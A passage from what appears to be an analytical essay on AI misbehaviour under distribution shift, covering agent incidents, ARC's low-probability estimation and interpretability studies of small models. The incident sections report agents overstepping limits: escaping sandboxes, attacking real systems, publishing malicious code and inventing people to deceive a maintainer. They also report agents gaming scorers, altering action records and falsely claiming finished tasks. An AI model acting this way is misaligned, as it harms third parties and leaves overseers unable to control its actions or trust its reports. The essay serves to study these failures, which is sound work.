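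The model showed little sign of planning ahead. When it worked around a security check in one session, it said so in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, which is evidence against a secret plan. In another session, it was told to share its results only inside the company, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to post them publicly. That looks partly like a mistake about whose instructions counted, although the model also spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions.

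OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. When it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. Here a limitation was causing bad behavior and removing it helped, the reverse of the cleaning robot example. A capability gain can therefore raise or lower the failure rate. OpenAI published no rates for the original misbehavior, so outsiders can't tell how common it was.

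### An old judgment applied to new models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had judged it an acceptable risk to give earlier models live internet access during cyber tests. In its *Incident Report*, AISI concedes that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's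 maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no harm from these actions, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

Nine runs out of 43 is 21 percent, which is far from rare. But we can infer little about ordinary use from this rate, because it comes from a single challenge under unusually permissive conditions. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

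Both the tools and the models matter here. Without internet access, the agents couldn't have contacted the maintainer, and AISI had not seen agents target real people in this way before. An incorrect prompt also contributed in some runs by leading the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. But agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed.

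AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete the task and that deception emerged as a by-product. The agent lied to a maintainer and invented people partway through a difficult task, but nothing in the report suggests that it had behaved well earlier to get this opportunity, as a deceptively aligned model would. It pursued its assigned goal of solving the challenge without the limits its testers had taken for granted. They hadn't told it to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

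The agent may still have acted on a mistaken belief that the maintainer was fictional, which would be a serious error about its situation. The alternative is that it knew he was real and treated him as an obstacle. AISI calls the evidence so far mixed, and can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real or how far it thought it was in a fictional scenario. AISI said it intended to work on an outside review with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

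### Real systems in a supposed simulation

Anthropic reported a clearer case of mistaken belief. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access, and found six in which the models broke into real systems belonging to three organizations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner.

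In the chemical plant example, the assistant learned about its new tool from a line in the input, but here a line in the input wrongly described the model as having no such tool. A tester who compared the opening instructions with the intended ones would have seen no distribution shift. The replies from the network were new inputs, so D did change during the run. But the same command could be a harmless move in a simulation or a real attack, depending on a fact that the instructions misstated, so a new tool is purely a change of D only if the input describes it accurately.

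Four of the six runs used a scenario with an unplanned trigger, because the fictional target company happened to share its name with a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real website and attacked that instead.

In the second incident, Mythos 5 prepared a malicious software package and noted that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognize the authorities vouching for the security of its connections, though they were genuine, and it took the computers' date of 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. The package it published was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

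Anthropic doesn't explain why 2026 seemed implausible to the model, but it was probably because the training data came mostly from earlier years. Every model eventually runs on dates later than its training data. If the tests include no such dates, every request that shows the current date contains something missing from D. An unfamiliar president or an unexpected war might have a similar effect.

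A later date is perhaps the easiest distribution shift to foresee, but its effect was much harder to predict. Hilton's imagined model waits until 2032 to misbehave. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 was waiting for 2026, yet the date still helped to remove its objection to a harmful act. This is one model's reasoning in one run, so it shows that a later date can have this effect but not how often it does.

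Unlike a deceptive model, Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought it was in a test. A test openly labeled as a simulation may therefore overestimate how badly a model would behave when it knows its actions are real. It may also underestimate the danger of a model that wrongly believes real events are simulated.

Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The third incident supports this view. An internal research model attacked a company it thought was part of the exercise, but stopped after concluding from new evidence that the target was real.

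The four runs with Opus 4.7 fit less well. In all four, the model eventually recognized that the system was real but never stopped for that reason. Anthropic says the models that continued did so because they assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its detailed account includes this reasoning for only two of the four runs. In the other two, we can't tell from the published account whether the model wrongly believed it had permission or prioritized finishing the task.

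The six runs are about one in 23,500 of those reviewed, but this rate isn't a useful forecast for any particular setting, because the total covers many different evaluations and Anthropic doesn't say how many runs used the scenario with the shared name. The company also warns against treating the incidents as a controlled comparison of its models. It had begun discussing an independent review with METR by the time it published the account.

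### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest of these incidents began with a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in the evaluation escaped their isolation in July and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

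In ExploitGym, an agent must use a specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the specified weakness can't give access to the flag. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task the models had solved before.

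METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in information about the scoring program or access to it, and this seemed to be the main motive for about 60 percent. About 30 percent seemed mainly interested in finding solutions or the records of other agents. Most agents had already worked out the correct flag by a shortcut, but continued because they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

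This is stronger evidence of a wrong goal than the other incidents. The evaluation was designed to measure whether an agent could exploit a particular weakness, but most of the agents pursued whatever would produce a passing score. Although they were wrong about the scorer, they generally did not mistakenly believe they had permission. METR found strong evidence that agents often recognized the behavior as unintended, and it found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

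Unlike in CoinRun, the wrong goal seems to have come from a flawed reward. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training reinforced it. In one training task, an agent obtained the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a high reward. The cheating was specification gaming that later carried over to a new situation. The unauthorized communication is closer to goal misgeneralization. OpenAI believes it grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together, though METR's investigation did not cover how any of the behavior arose.

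Once the attack was under way, the agents planned extensively, dividing up the work and developing tools over several days. But nothing in METR's account of the main message board suggests that they had been waiting for an opportunity to attack Hugging Face. The account starts with one agent that couldn't solve its task, noticed that it could leave messages for others and asked for help. Some agents later waited until another agent told them to go ahead, so here too an unplanned trigger led to planned ones.

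The developers, by contrast, had some warning. Agents had used improvised message boards during training since May, and an OpenAI team noticed one late that month. The people who led the response to a related outage in July did not recognize its significance. If this information had been shared better, the developers might have tested what the agents would do with such a board.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Such a combination may be less rare than it looks, because one factor can lead to another. An impossible task gives a persistent agent more time to look for other routes, and that search can lead it to the messages. As an invented example, if each factor had a probability of one in 100 and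 they were independent, all three would occur together once in a million runs. If an impossible task instead led to long persistence half the time, and persistence led to the messages half the time, all three would occur together once in 400 runs.

The messages also made D unusually hard to specify, because each agent's output could become part of another agent's input. The agents were therefore creating their own distribution shift as they worked. A tester who ran them one at a time on a fixed list of tasks would never have sampled those inputs, even with the right model and the right tasks.

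After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This is reassuring for users of that product, but a developer who tested only that version could have underestimated the rate in the evaluation by a factor of 100.

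METR's evidence on motive has limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI defined the period they could investigate and could remove nonpublic information from their report. The investigators had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning but could not run the main model themselves. The records were so long that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully.

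In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did try to alter records of their actions, but mainly to mislead the scorer. The investigation did not examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Misbehavior in unusual use

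All these incidents happened in evaluations or limited internal use. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes more ordinary failures, based mainly on its author's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often claimed to have finished tasks they had not finished, and played down problems. On very difficult tasks, they also cheated without making this clear. The author often gave them large projects to complete without supervision, a use he describes as "somewhat out-of-distribution". He expects such problems to appear much less when someone works closely with a model on typical programming tasks.

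The author doesn't think the models have coherent misaligned goals or are sabotaging work on purpose. He suspects a mixture of habits that made work look successful in training, especially where graders had trouble checking it. The errors did tend to make the work look better than it was, which random mistakes would not explain. But when he asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted that it hadn't, which is hard to reconcile with a determined effort to deceive him.

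The misbehavior he saw could have come from his unusual use of the model. But his tasks were also harder, longer and more difficult to check than typical programming, and any of these differences could have caused it. Separating these explanations would require comparing familiar and unfamiliar tasks that were equally difficult and equally easy to check.

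## Choosing inputs for a change nobody has foreseen

Testers can include automated chemistry laboratories in the input distribution D if somebody expects a customer to connect the engineering assistant to one. Otherwise, D has to give laboratories some weight without anyone deciding to include them. A list of test inputs can't do this. The Alignment Research Center points out that a red team that can't find a failing input also can't write a finite list that contains one, so the failure probability over any list it writes is zero. The inputs have to come from a rule that can produce inputs nobody wrote down.

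### Noise and red teams

The simplest rule is to add noise to the training inputs. For example, a program could copy each training prompt and give every word a one-in-100 chance of being replaced by a random word from a vocabulary of 50,000. This would cover failures on prompts a word or two away from familiar ones, such as those of the fish-recipe model when a fishing trip replaced the road trip. The noise would turn "road" into "fishing" about once in five million copies. That is too rare for a small test to find, but a good estimator should be able to handle a probability that small.

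The noise is much less likely to produce a coherent description of a new tool. To put 30 particular words in the right places, it would have to make 30 such swaps, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰¹. More noise widens D, and in the limit every string of words is equally likely. The center notes that this uniform distribution must contain a catastrophic input if one exists. But any particular 100-word input then has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and nearly all inputs are gibberish. Failures on gibberish could easily outnumber the realistic ones. The center concedes this, but thinks making a model safer on random inputs might still make it somewhat safer in practice.

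Red teams can produce more realistic inputs by having another AI system modify training inputs or write new ones. This system turns random numbers into documents, so it defines a distribution even if nobody sees most of them. If it mentioned automated laboratories as rarely as in the earlier example, the red team would have to run about a billion projects to expect one failure. A good estimator could find the risk by analyzing this system together with the one being tested.

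This method would catch new combinations of things the generating system can already describe, but it would miss anything the system never writes about. A language model with training data that ends in 2025 can invent a war in 2031, but the invented war is unlikely to match a real one. The model's instructions also limit what it writes, and they come from the same people who failed to foresee the change.

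A generator does at least make D exact, because D becomes the output of a known network fed with random noise. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked on the center's theoretical research until January 2025 and left skeptical of its plans, doubts that this helps much. In a discussion under the post, he argues that a generator "just passes the buck" because it learned from real data, so an estimator that has to analyze the assistant now has to analyze the generator as well.

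### Blanks and conditions

Hilton suggests a different approach to the model that starts misbehaving in 2032. Testers who forge newspapers from that year would randomize the president's name and any other detail they can't fill in convincingly, in the hope that some combination will look real to the model.

Suppose the model checks eight details in a newspaper, each with 50 possible values, and only one combination passes. A random newspaper would pass about once in 39 trillion attempts. Testers would almost certainly never come across one that passes, but an estimator that found the eight checks inside the model could multiply their probabilities, as in Hilton's example of the three neurons.

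Randomizing details works when testers know roughly what kind of change is coming. If they expect the assistant to get a new laboratory tool, they can randomize the tool's name, its functions and the format of its replies. But everything they don't randomize stays as they imagine it. If people in 2032 no longer get their news from articles, test articles with randomized names won't resemble what the model actually reads.

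Hilton also mentions that testers might define D implicitly, by a condition that the inputs must meet, such as having a hash that begins with a long string of zeros. Nobody can produce such an input, but an estimator might be able to assume the condition holds and work out what the model would do. Testers who suspected Christiano's RSA-2048 trigger could likewise define D as documents containing two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048. They would still have to guess that the trigger was the solution to this puzzle and not to some other one.

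A condition could in principle cover a change without naming it. For example, "the assistant can take an action that was never available in training" would cover the laboratory, nanotechnology and tools that nobody has invented yet. This condition would be close to ideal, but an estimator needs one that a program can check, and it's hard to see how anyone would write that program.

A condition also doesn't specify how likely each input is. It can only filter a starting distribution. Filtering may make a very unlikely input likely, but it can't add an input that had zero probability to begin with. Hilton says only that an estimation algorithm might be able to process a distribution defined this way.

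### The ice-cream question

After Hilton described the method, a listener asked why, if distribution shift is the main concern, we should expect to learn anything about a more adversarial distribution from the probability of a catastrophe on a "vanilla" one. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same problem, since testers always need to think of plausible situations, and that estimation generalizes the idea. He added that he wasn't sure this was a very good answer.

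The reply deals with part of the question. Hilton proposes that testers look for a distribution on which the trigger has some chance of appearing, rather than estimate over ordinary inputs and assume the result carries over. Finding such a distribution should be easier than finding an input that sets off the trigger, but the reply doesn't explain how testers would do it.

In a second question, he was pressed on this with an example from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Evolution favored humans who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants like ice cream. Nobody watching those early humans eat would have predicted a taste for something frozen. Similarly, the thing that best satisfies an AI's wrongly learned goal might be something no tester would think to offer it.

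Hilton answered with the newspapers. This reply is better than it may seem, because testers only need a D in which ice cream occurs and don't have to predict that people will like it. If they describe foods by sugar, fat, salt, texture and temperature, with ten levels of each, the 100,000 combinations will include a very sweet, fatty, smooth, frozen food without anyone having to single it out.

But if the testers left out temperature, perhaps because early humans ate so little frozen food, their 10,000 foods would not include ice cream. So Hilton's method can cover an unexpected value of something that testers already vary, but it doesn't help with something they never thought to vary, which seems to be what worried the listener. The newspaper case is easier because the testers already suspect that the date matters. The regret-seeking adversary in the maze experiments had a similar limit.

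### Three rare properties

Some of the difficulty remains even when testers can draw real prompts and understand the model well. In his post on low-probability estimation, Matolcsi imagines an estimator has found that a model acts catastrophically exactly when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. The testers can process at most 10,000 prompts, and each property appears in only two of them.

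If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is:

(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹²

If they always occur together, it is:

2/10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁴

The second figure is 25 million times the first. Across a billion prompts, the second figure would mean about 200,000 catastrophes, while the first would mean less than a one percent chance of one. If the properties never occur together, the probability is zero.

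Testers would notice a perfect correlation, because the same two prompts would have all three properties and the model would fail on both. They could miss a weaker correlation. Suppose one in every 100,000 prompts comes from some kind of angry user and has all three properties, and otherwise the properties occur separately. A sample of 10,000 would contain no such prompt about 90 percent of the time. The testers would then see nothing wrong with assuming independence, and their estimate would be too low by a factor of more than a million.

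More prompts would help, but examining the model more closely might not, because how often the three properties coincide depends on the people who write the prompts. The model's weights determine what happens when they do. As Matolcsi puts it, the correlation "lives in the real-world input distribution, and not in the model". The correlation can also change while the model stays the same. If a false and insulting message went viral and thousands of people pasted it into their prompts, the three properties could start to appear together within a day.

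Matolcsi calls facts of this sort empirical regularities. His simplest example is that GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama". It does so because a man of that name became president, which nobody could work out from the rest of the network. An estimator has to accept some such facts without explanation. But if it accepted "the model behaves nicely when asked to" in the same way, it would be assuming what developers want to check.

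### When the model can search the web

Web search makes this problem worse, because it adds inputs that nobody can collect in advance. Matolcsi asks how likely ChatGPT is to write at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you" when the prompt is ten random words from an English dictionary. He thinks this probability is already impossible to estimate reliably, because a story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways.

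D is clear in that example because anyone can draw ten words from a dictionary. If ChatGPT can also run Google searches while it writes, the probability depends on which pages it finds, and its earlier words affect what it searches for. Five searches that could each return any of 1,000 pages would allow 10¹⁵ possible sequences of pages. Their probabilities depend on what other people have published and how Google ranks it. Both can change overnight, and even a perfect analysis of ChatGPT would not include them.

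Some outside tools don't cause this difficulty. When a model runs a Python program, the result follows from the code, so an estimator could in principle analyze the model and the Python interpreter together. Hilton accepts that a practical method would have to handle this, and says it sounds "scarily ambitious". But the estimator has no code from which to work out the contents of a web page or a human's reply.

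### Sampling the world and analyzing the model

The center's newer answer depends on this difference between code and the outside world. According to its 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the center's researchers still expected in 2025 to treat some logical facts as unexplained regularities, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. They now think an estimator should explain everything in a purely computational system, and should learn facts from data only when the inputs come from an unknown distribution.

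*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains why the center thinks this is safe. Analyzing a network can't reveal how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, so someone has to measure it. The center normally avoids assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior, because gradient descent has optimized the model to look good and may have produced one that fools its testers. Nothing has optimized the outside world in that way, unless someone has poisoned the data. An estimator can therefore learn about the world by sampling, provided it still analyzes the model mechanistically.

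Suppose, for example, that each input is a single number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and analysis of the model reveals that it fails whenever the number exceeds 5. If the true mean is 0, the failure probability is about three in ten million, and 10,000 samples will almost certainly contain no failure. But we can use those samples to estimate the mean to within about 0.02, and therefore the failure probability to within about 11 percent.

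The calculation assumes that the bell curve is accurate far out in the tail, where the testers have no data. Real inputs may not fit the curve there. When Hilton and his colleagues modeled a network's output scores with a bell curve, the fit was poor in the tails, where rare failures occur.

It also assumes that future inputs will come from the same curve. If the mean later rises from 0 to 1, failures become about 110 times as common, and the testers couldn't have predicted that from any number of earlier samples. The center is right that ordinary changes aren't designed to fool anyone, but an unforeseen one can still make old samples misleading. Its answer could solve the problem of the three properties in a stable world with enough data, but it can't account for a viral message that nobody has written yet.

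The center's reply to Matolcsi adds that an estimator should model roughly the same facts about the environment as the AI does. An estimator that learned everything about the environment that affects the AI's training loss would have learned at least as much about it as training could have taught the AI. This standard usefully limits what the estimator has to learn, but a change that comes after training has no effect on the training loss, so an estimator could meet the standard and still contain no information about the change.

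This work is at an early stage. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the center has spent very little time on real data, though the center now sees a series of bounded technical questions where it once had no approach. In the discussion with Matolcsi, one of the center's researchers conceded that no realistic application to alignment can avoid empirical regularities. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives the center about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. One of those goals is to separate learning about the environment from testing the model's own mechanisms.

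### Forecasts and training over a constructed distribution

None of these methods forecasts the real risk from a change nobody has foreseen. An estimate of 10⁻¹² over noisy prompts or randomized newspapers applies only to those inputs, and nobody can say how much more common dangerous inputs will be in deployment.

Developers can still make a conditional forecast for a change they have thought of. Suppose they estimate that the assistant fails on one laboratory request in 1,000, and the sales staff expect laboratories to send one percent of all requests. They would then expect one request in 100,000 to be a laboratory request on which the assistant fails. The one percent comes from knowledge of the customers rather than of the model, and nobody can provide such an estimate for a change that nobody has thought of. Matolcsi is similarly pessimistic about forecasts of random misbehavior, because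 he expects that the model usually has no information about how often something will trigger it.

A constructed D is more promising for training, because it doesn't have to match deployment. An attacker would look for distributions on which the estimated failure probability is high, and developers would then train the model to lower it. In the simplest version the center describes, D is a normal distribution over the network's inputs, and the attacker picks the means and covariances that make the estimate as high as possible.

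This search has an advantage over looking for a failing input because the attacker can detect progress before any failure appears. If a change to D raises the estimate from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁵, the attacker is getting closer, even though ordinary tests would show no failures in either case. The attacker could be led to laboratories this way without suspecting them beforehand, as long as the available changes to D can make laboratories more common.

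Matolcsi thinks the idea is worth pursuing, even with far simpler tools than the center has in mind, but he sees several difficulties. Describing a complicated distribution in which every sample is realistic is very hard. It is harder still to predict that a model might misbehave on that distribution when nobody can point to a single input where the model would. The estimate also has to stay reliable while developers train against it.

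Matolcsi also warns that false alarms can swamp a very small probability. Suppose false alarms contribute 10⁻⁶ to the estimate and a real trigger contributes 10⁻²⁰. Removing the trigger completely would lower the total by only one part in 100 trillion, so training would do almost nothing to remove it. His example is RSA-2048, but the same arithmetic applies to a laboratory that appears in D only through random noise. Training would work better on a separate D for new tools, where laboratories might make up one request in 1,000.

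Someone would still have to think of new tools as a category, but they wouldn't have to think of the laboratory itself. The training might also help with changes outside the category, if it corrected the wrong goal and not just the model's behavior with the tools in D. Adversarial training gives weak protection against search methods it didn't use, which is a reason not to count on this.

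## Whether a model's internals predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs

If developers could find the wrong goal itself, they might not need a test input for a change they didn't foresee. A proxy goal guides a model's ordinary behavior as well as its failures. The assistant that values quiet control rooms presumably does so on every request, including those where a quiet plant is also safe. Someone who could read its computation might see that it gives weight to the noise of an alarm and none to the gas. They could conclude that it would silence the alarm if it were able to, without foreseeing which tool a customer would give it.

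This hope could fail in several ways. The wrong goal might have no effect on familiar inputs, so examining the model on those inputs would not reveal it. It might be active but hard to distinguish from the intended goal, since both lead to the same behavior in nearly all cases. Or the mechanism might work differently once the inputs change. Researchers have run experiments relevant to each of these possibilities, though mostly on very small models.

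### What behavior cannot settle

Friedl and colleagues define goal-environment ambiguity, the situation that makes it necessary to look inside a model. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, on every training distribution, exactly the same policies are best for both. The mazes with the cheese always in the corner are an example. Friedl and colleagues prove that training under this condition may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

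The proof makes strong assumptions: that the two goals agree exactly in training, that the agent is perfectly capable in training and elsewhere, and that the training method doesn't favor one perfectly performing agent over another. For their results about honest answers, Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent divides the world into the same variables as its developers and makes no mistakes about what it observes.

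The result limits what developers can guarantee by rewarding behavior. Each agent in the proof is defined only as a map from each distribution to the policy the agent follows there. It has no internals to inspect, so the result doesn't limit what developers could learn from a real model's internals. Friedl and colleagues say that understanding an agent's model of the world can help to predict its behavior on new distributions. They leave for future work the idea of training with feedback from interpretability methods, which are methods for studying how a network computes its outputs.

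A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine its output on every possible input, apart from any deliberate randomness. If two networks of the same design would act differently on some input, their weights must differ. The weights therefore contain information about how a network would act on unfamiliar inputs that its observed behavior may not reveal, although researchers may not be able to extract it.

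A model's activations on familiar inputs may not be enough to predict its behavior on unfamiliar ones. Suppose two networks differ only in the connections leading out of one neuron, and that neuron never fires on familiar inputs. All their activations will match on those inputs, even if one network would output a proposal for a doomsday device once the neuron fired. An analysis of activations on familiar inputs alone can therefore fail to distinguish the two networks, just as a behavioral test can.

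### A policy small enough to read

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) includes a case study in which reading a policy exposed a wrong goal before any test on shifted inputs. The details appear in an earlier paper, *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). An agent had to cross a small grid containing lava to reach a goal square. In training, the goal square was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent's policy was a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about whether a certain object occupied a certain square near the agent.

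The agent solved the training grid consistently. The tree that controlled it had rules for keeping an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and for not stepping into lava. It had not learned to get around lava or head for the goal. From reading the tree, the researchers expected the agent to get stuck when they moved the goal and the lava, and it did. Agents controlled by neural networks failed in the same way, but the researchers could not have read their policies to foresee the failure. After the researchers retrained the agent on grids with random layouts, the new tree had rules for recognizing the goal and walking into it, and the agent solved the shifted grids.

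The researchers made a correct prediction before the test, which is what the hope of predicting behavior from internals requires. But the grid's designers built it to test for misgeneralization, so the researchers knew what kind of mistake to look for. The agent also got stuck instead of competently pursuing another goal. Langosco and colleagues, who introduced the CoinRun agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), criticized earlier work for mostly failing to separate wrong goals from lost capabilities. The wall-following agent's failure seems to fall somewhere between the two.

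The larger difficulty is that the trees in these experiments were small, with about 50 nodes on average, and on some tasks they did much worse than neural networks. In a simulated moon landing, the tree averaged −57 points and the network 241. The usual alternative is to train a network and then fit a tree that imitates it. In the researchers' comparison, agents using such trees scored between 2.5 and 3.4 standard deviations below the networks they imitated. On the lava grid the imitations did about as well as the network, but this doesn't show that they had copied its goal, because an agent that follows walls and one that seeks the goal would both score well there.

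A network can also have more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents, which has 3.5 million parameters. In unfamiliar mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese instead of the corner, and the paper concludes that the network pursues multiple goals. Someone who found only the mechanism for reaching the corner would mispredict the agent's behavior in some mazes, because they wouldn't know what determines whether it goes to the corner or the cheese.

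### Predicting which rule a model has learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested predictions on 270 small transformers that they had trained to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The valid strings in training were properly nested, like "(())", and the invalid ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like "((()". A model could label every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets of each kind.

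Every model reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested the models on strings like "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but closes one that was never open. These strings are valid under the counting rule but invalid under the nesting rule. Of the 270 models, 66 classified every such string as valid, and 28 classified at least 90 percent of them as invalid. The other 176 fell in between.

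To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers used only familiar strings to examine its attention heads, which control how much each position in a string draws on the others. In some models, a head consistently distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from the positions where they had not. Counting alone does not require this distinction, so the researchers expected models with such a head to apply the nesting rule to new strings.

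The prediction held up well among the 180 models with two or three layers. Of the models with such a head, 96 percent labeled most of the new strings by the nesting rule. Of all the models that did so, 68 percent had the head.

Li and colleagues also tested predictors on held-out models. The table shows how often each predictor ranked a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

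| Basis of the prediction | Held-out models, familiar training settings | Held-out models, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the attention head | 85% | 73% |
| General statistics about attention | 88% | 75% |
| Training settings alone | 95% | 54% |

The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights the model doesn't need. A developer who had already trained many similar models and tested them on the new strings would have predicted behavior better by using these settings and ignoring the internals. When a model's settings were new, they were almost useless for prediction, while its internals still gave some information. Someone building a new general assistant is probably closer to the second case, since few developers train hundreds of similar models and observe them all after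 a shift.

A second experiment used 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. In training, a model could succeed by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results on a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives an ungrammatical sentence. Li and colleagues found a head that attended to the main auxiliary in 59 of the models, and 76 percent of those 59 followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. But the reported figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 models followed that rule, so someone who predicted it for every model would have been right nearly as often.

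### Where the bracket predictions broke down

The heads predicted the models' behavior better than they explained it. In the bracket models, a quarter of the heads of the most common type switched to attending to positions they normally ignored when given the new strings. Other heads of this type kept their usual pattern but seemed to hinder the rule they predicted. When the researchers forced attention in those models to spread evenly over all earlier positions, the models followed the nesting rule more closely, so a developer who removed such a head to get rid of the rule would have strengthened it.

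The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but had large effects on the new ones. The two effects were weakly correlated, at 0.24. A component can therefore look unimportant in every experiment on familiar inputs but matter a great deal after a shift. Li and colleagues suggest that models may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar data but become unreliable on other data.

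On the new strings, 18 models followed neither rule and instead called a string valid if it began with an opening bracket. None of them did this on familiar strings, where this rule would have mislabeled about one in four. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues think that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

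If so, a wrong rule can survive training without detectably affecting familiar behavior, and someone who studied only that behavior and its causes could miss it. This weakens Christiano's argument that a malign failure has to use machinery that already runs on the training data, because a mechanism could have been useful early in training and inactive by the end. But checking the first bracket takes almost no intelligence, so the result doesn't show that anything as complex as a competently pursued goal could survive in the same way.

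### Simplified accounts that stop matching

A large network contains too many numbers for anyone to follow, so any explanation of it has to simplify. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether common simplifications remain accurate on new data. They trained small transformers to predict the correct closing bracket in strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then replaced part of each model with a simplified version and compared the resulting predictions with the original model's.

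One simplification kept only the directions in which the model's attention data varied most across a sample of training strings. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of nesting. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still made almost no mistakes but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so someone who trusted the simplified model would have expected failures that didn't happen.

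Another simplification, which made the model attend to a single bracket at a time, matched the original even on unfamiliar patterns, but not on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75 percent of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better. Anyone using the simplified version to predict the original's behavior would have missed some real failures, which is the more dangerous mistake. Matching the original on one kind of unfamiliar data therefore doesn't guarantee a match on another.

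Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifications keep the features that vary most in the data, such as whether the current depth is odd or even. A feature that varies little can still be essential in a new situation. Including unfamiliar data when making the simplification might help in some cases, but developers don't have such data for a change they haven't foreseen. The Alignment Research Center's estimators also simplify a model's activations, so they could lose such a feature too.

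The problem also appeared in somewhat larger models trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The match was worst when simplifying a single attention head that seemed to help the model copy earlier words. Agreement on repeated words fell to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the new languages. However, agreement did not drop noticeably on Java code with unusually deep nesting.

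Later evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which features that caused a model's answers on familiar data predicted its errors on unfamiliar data better than other features did. They also cite a 2026 study in which Gurnee and colleagues inspected a model's attention patterns, predicted a specific way it would fail, and confirmed the prediction by constructing a kind of visual illusion. But they also cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that features that control a model's behavior on one kind of data might not control it on another.

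### Using an interpretation to choose a test

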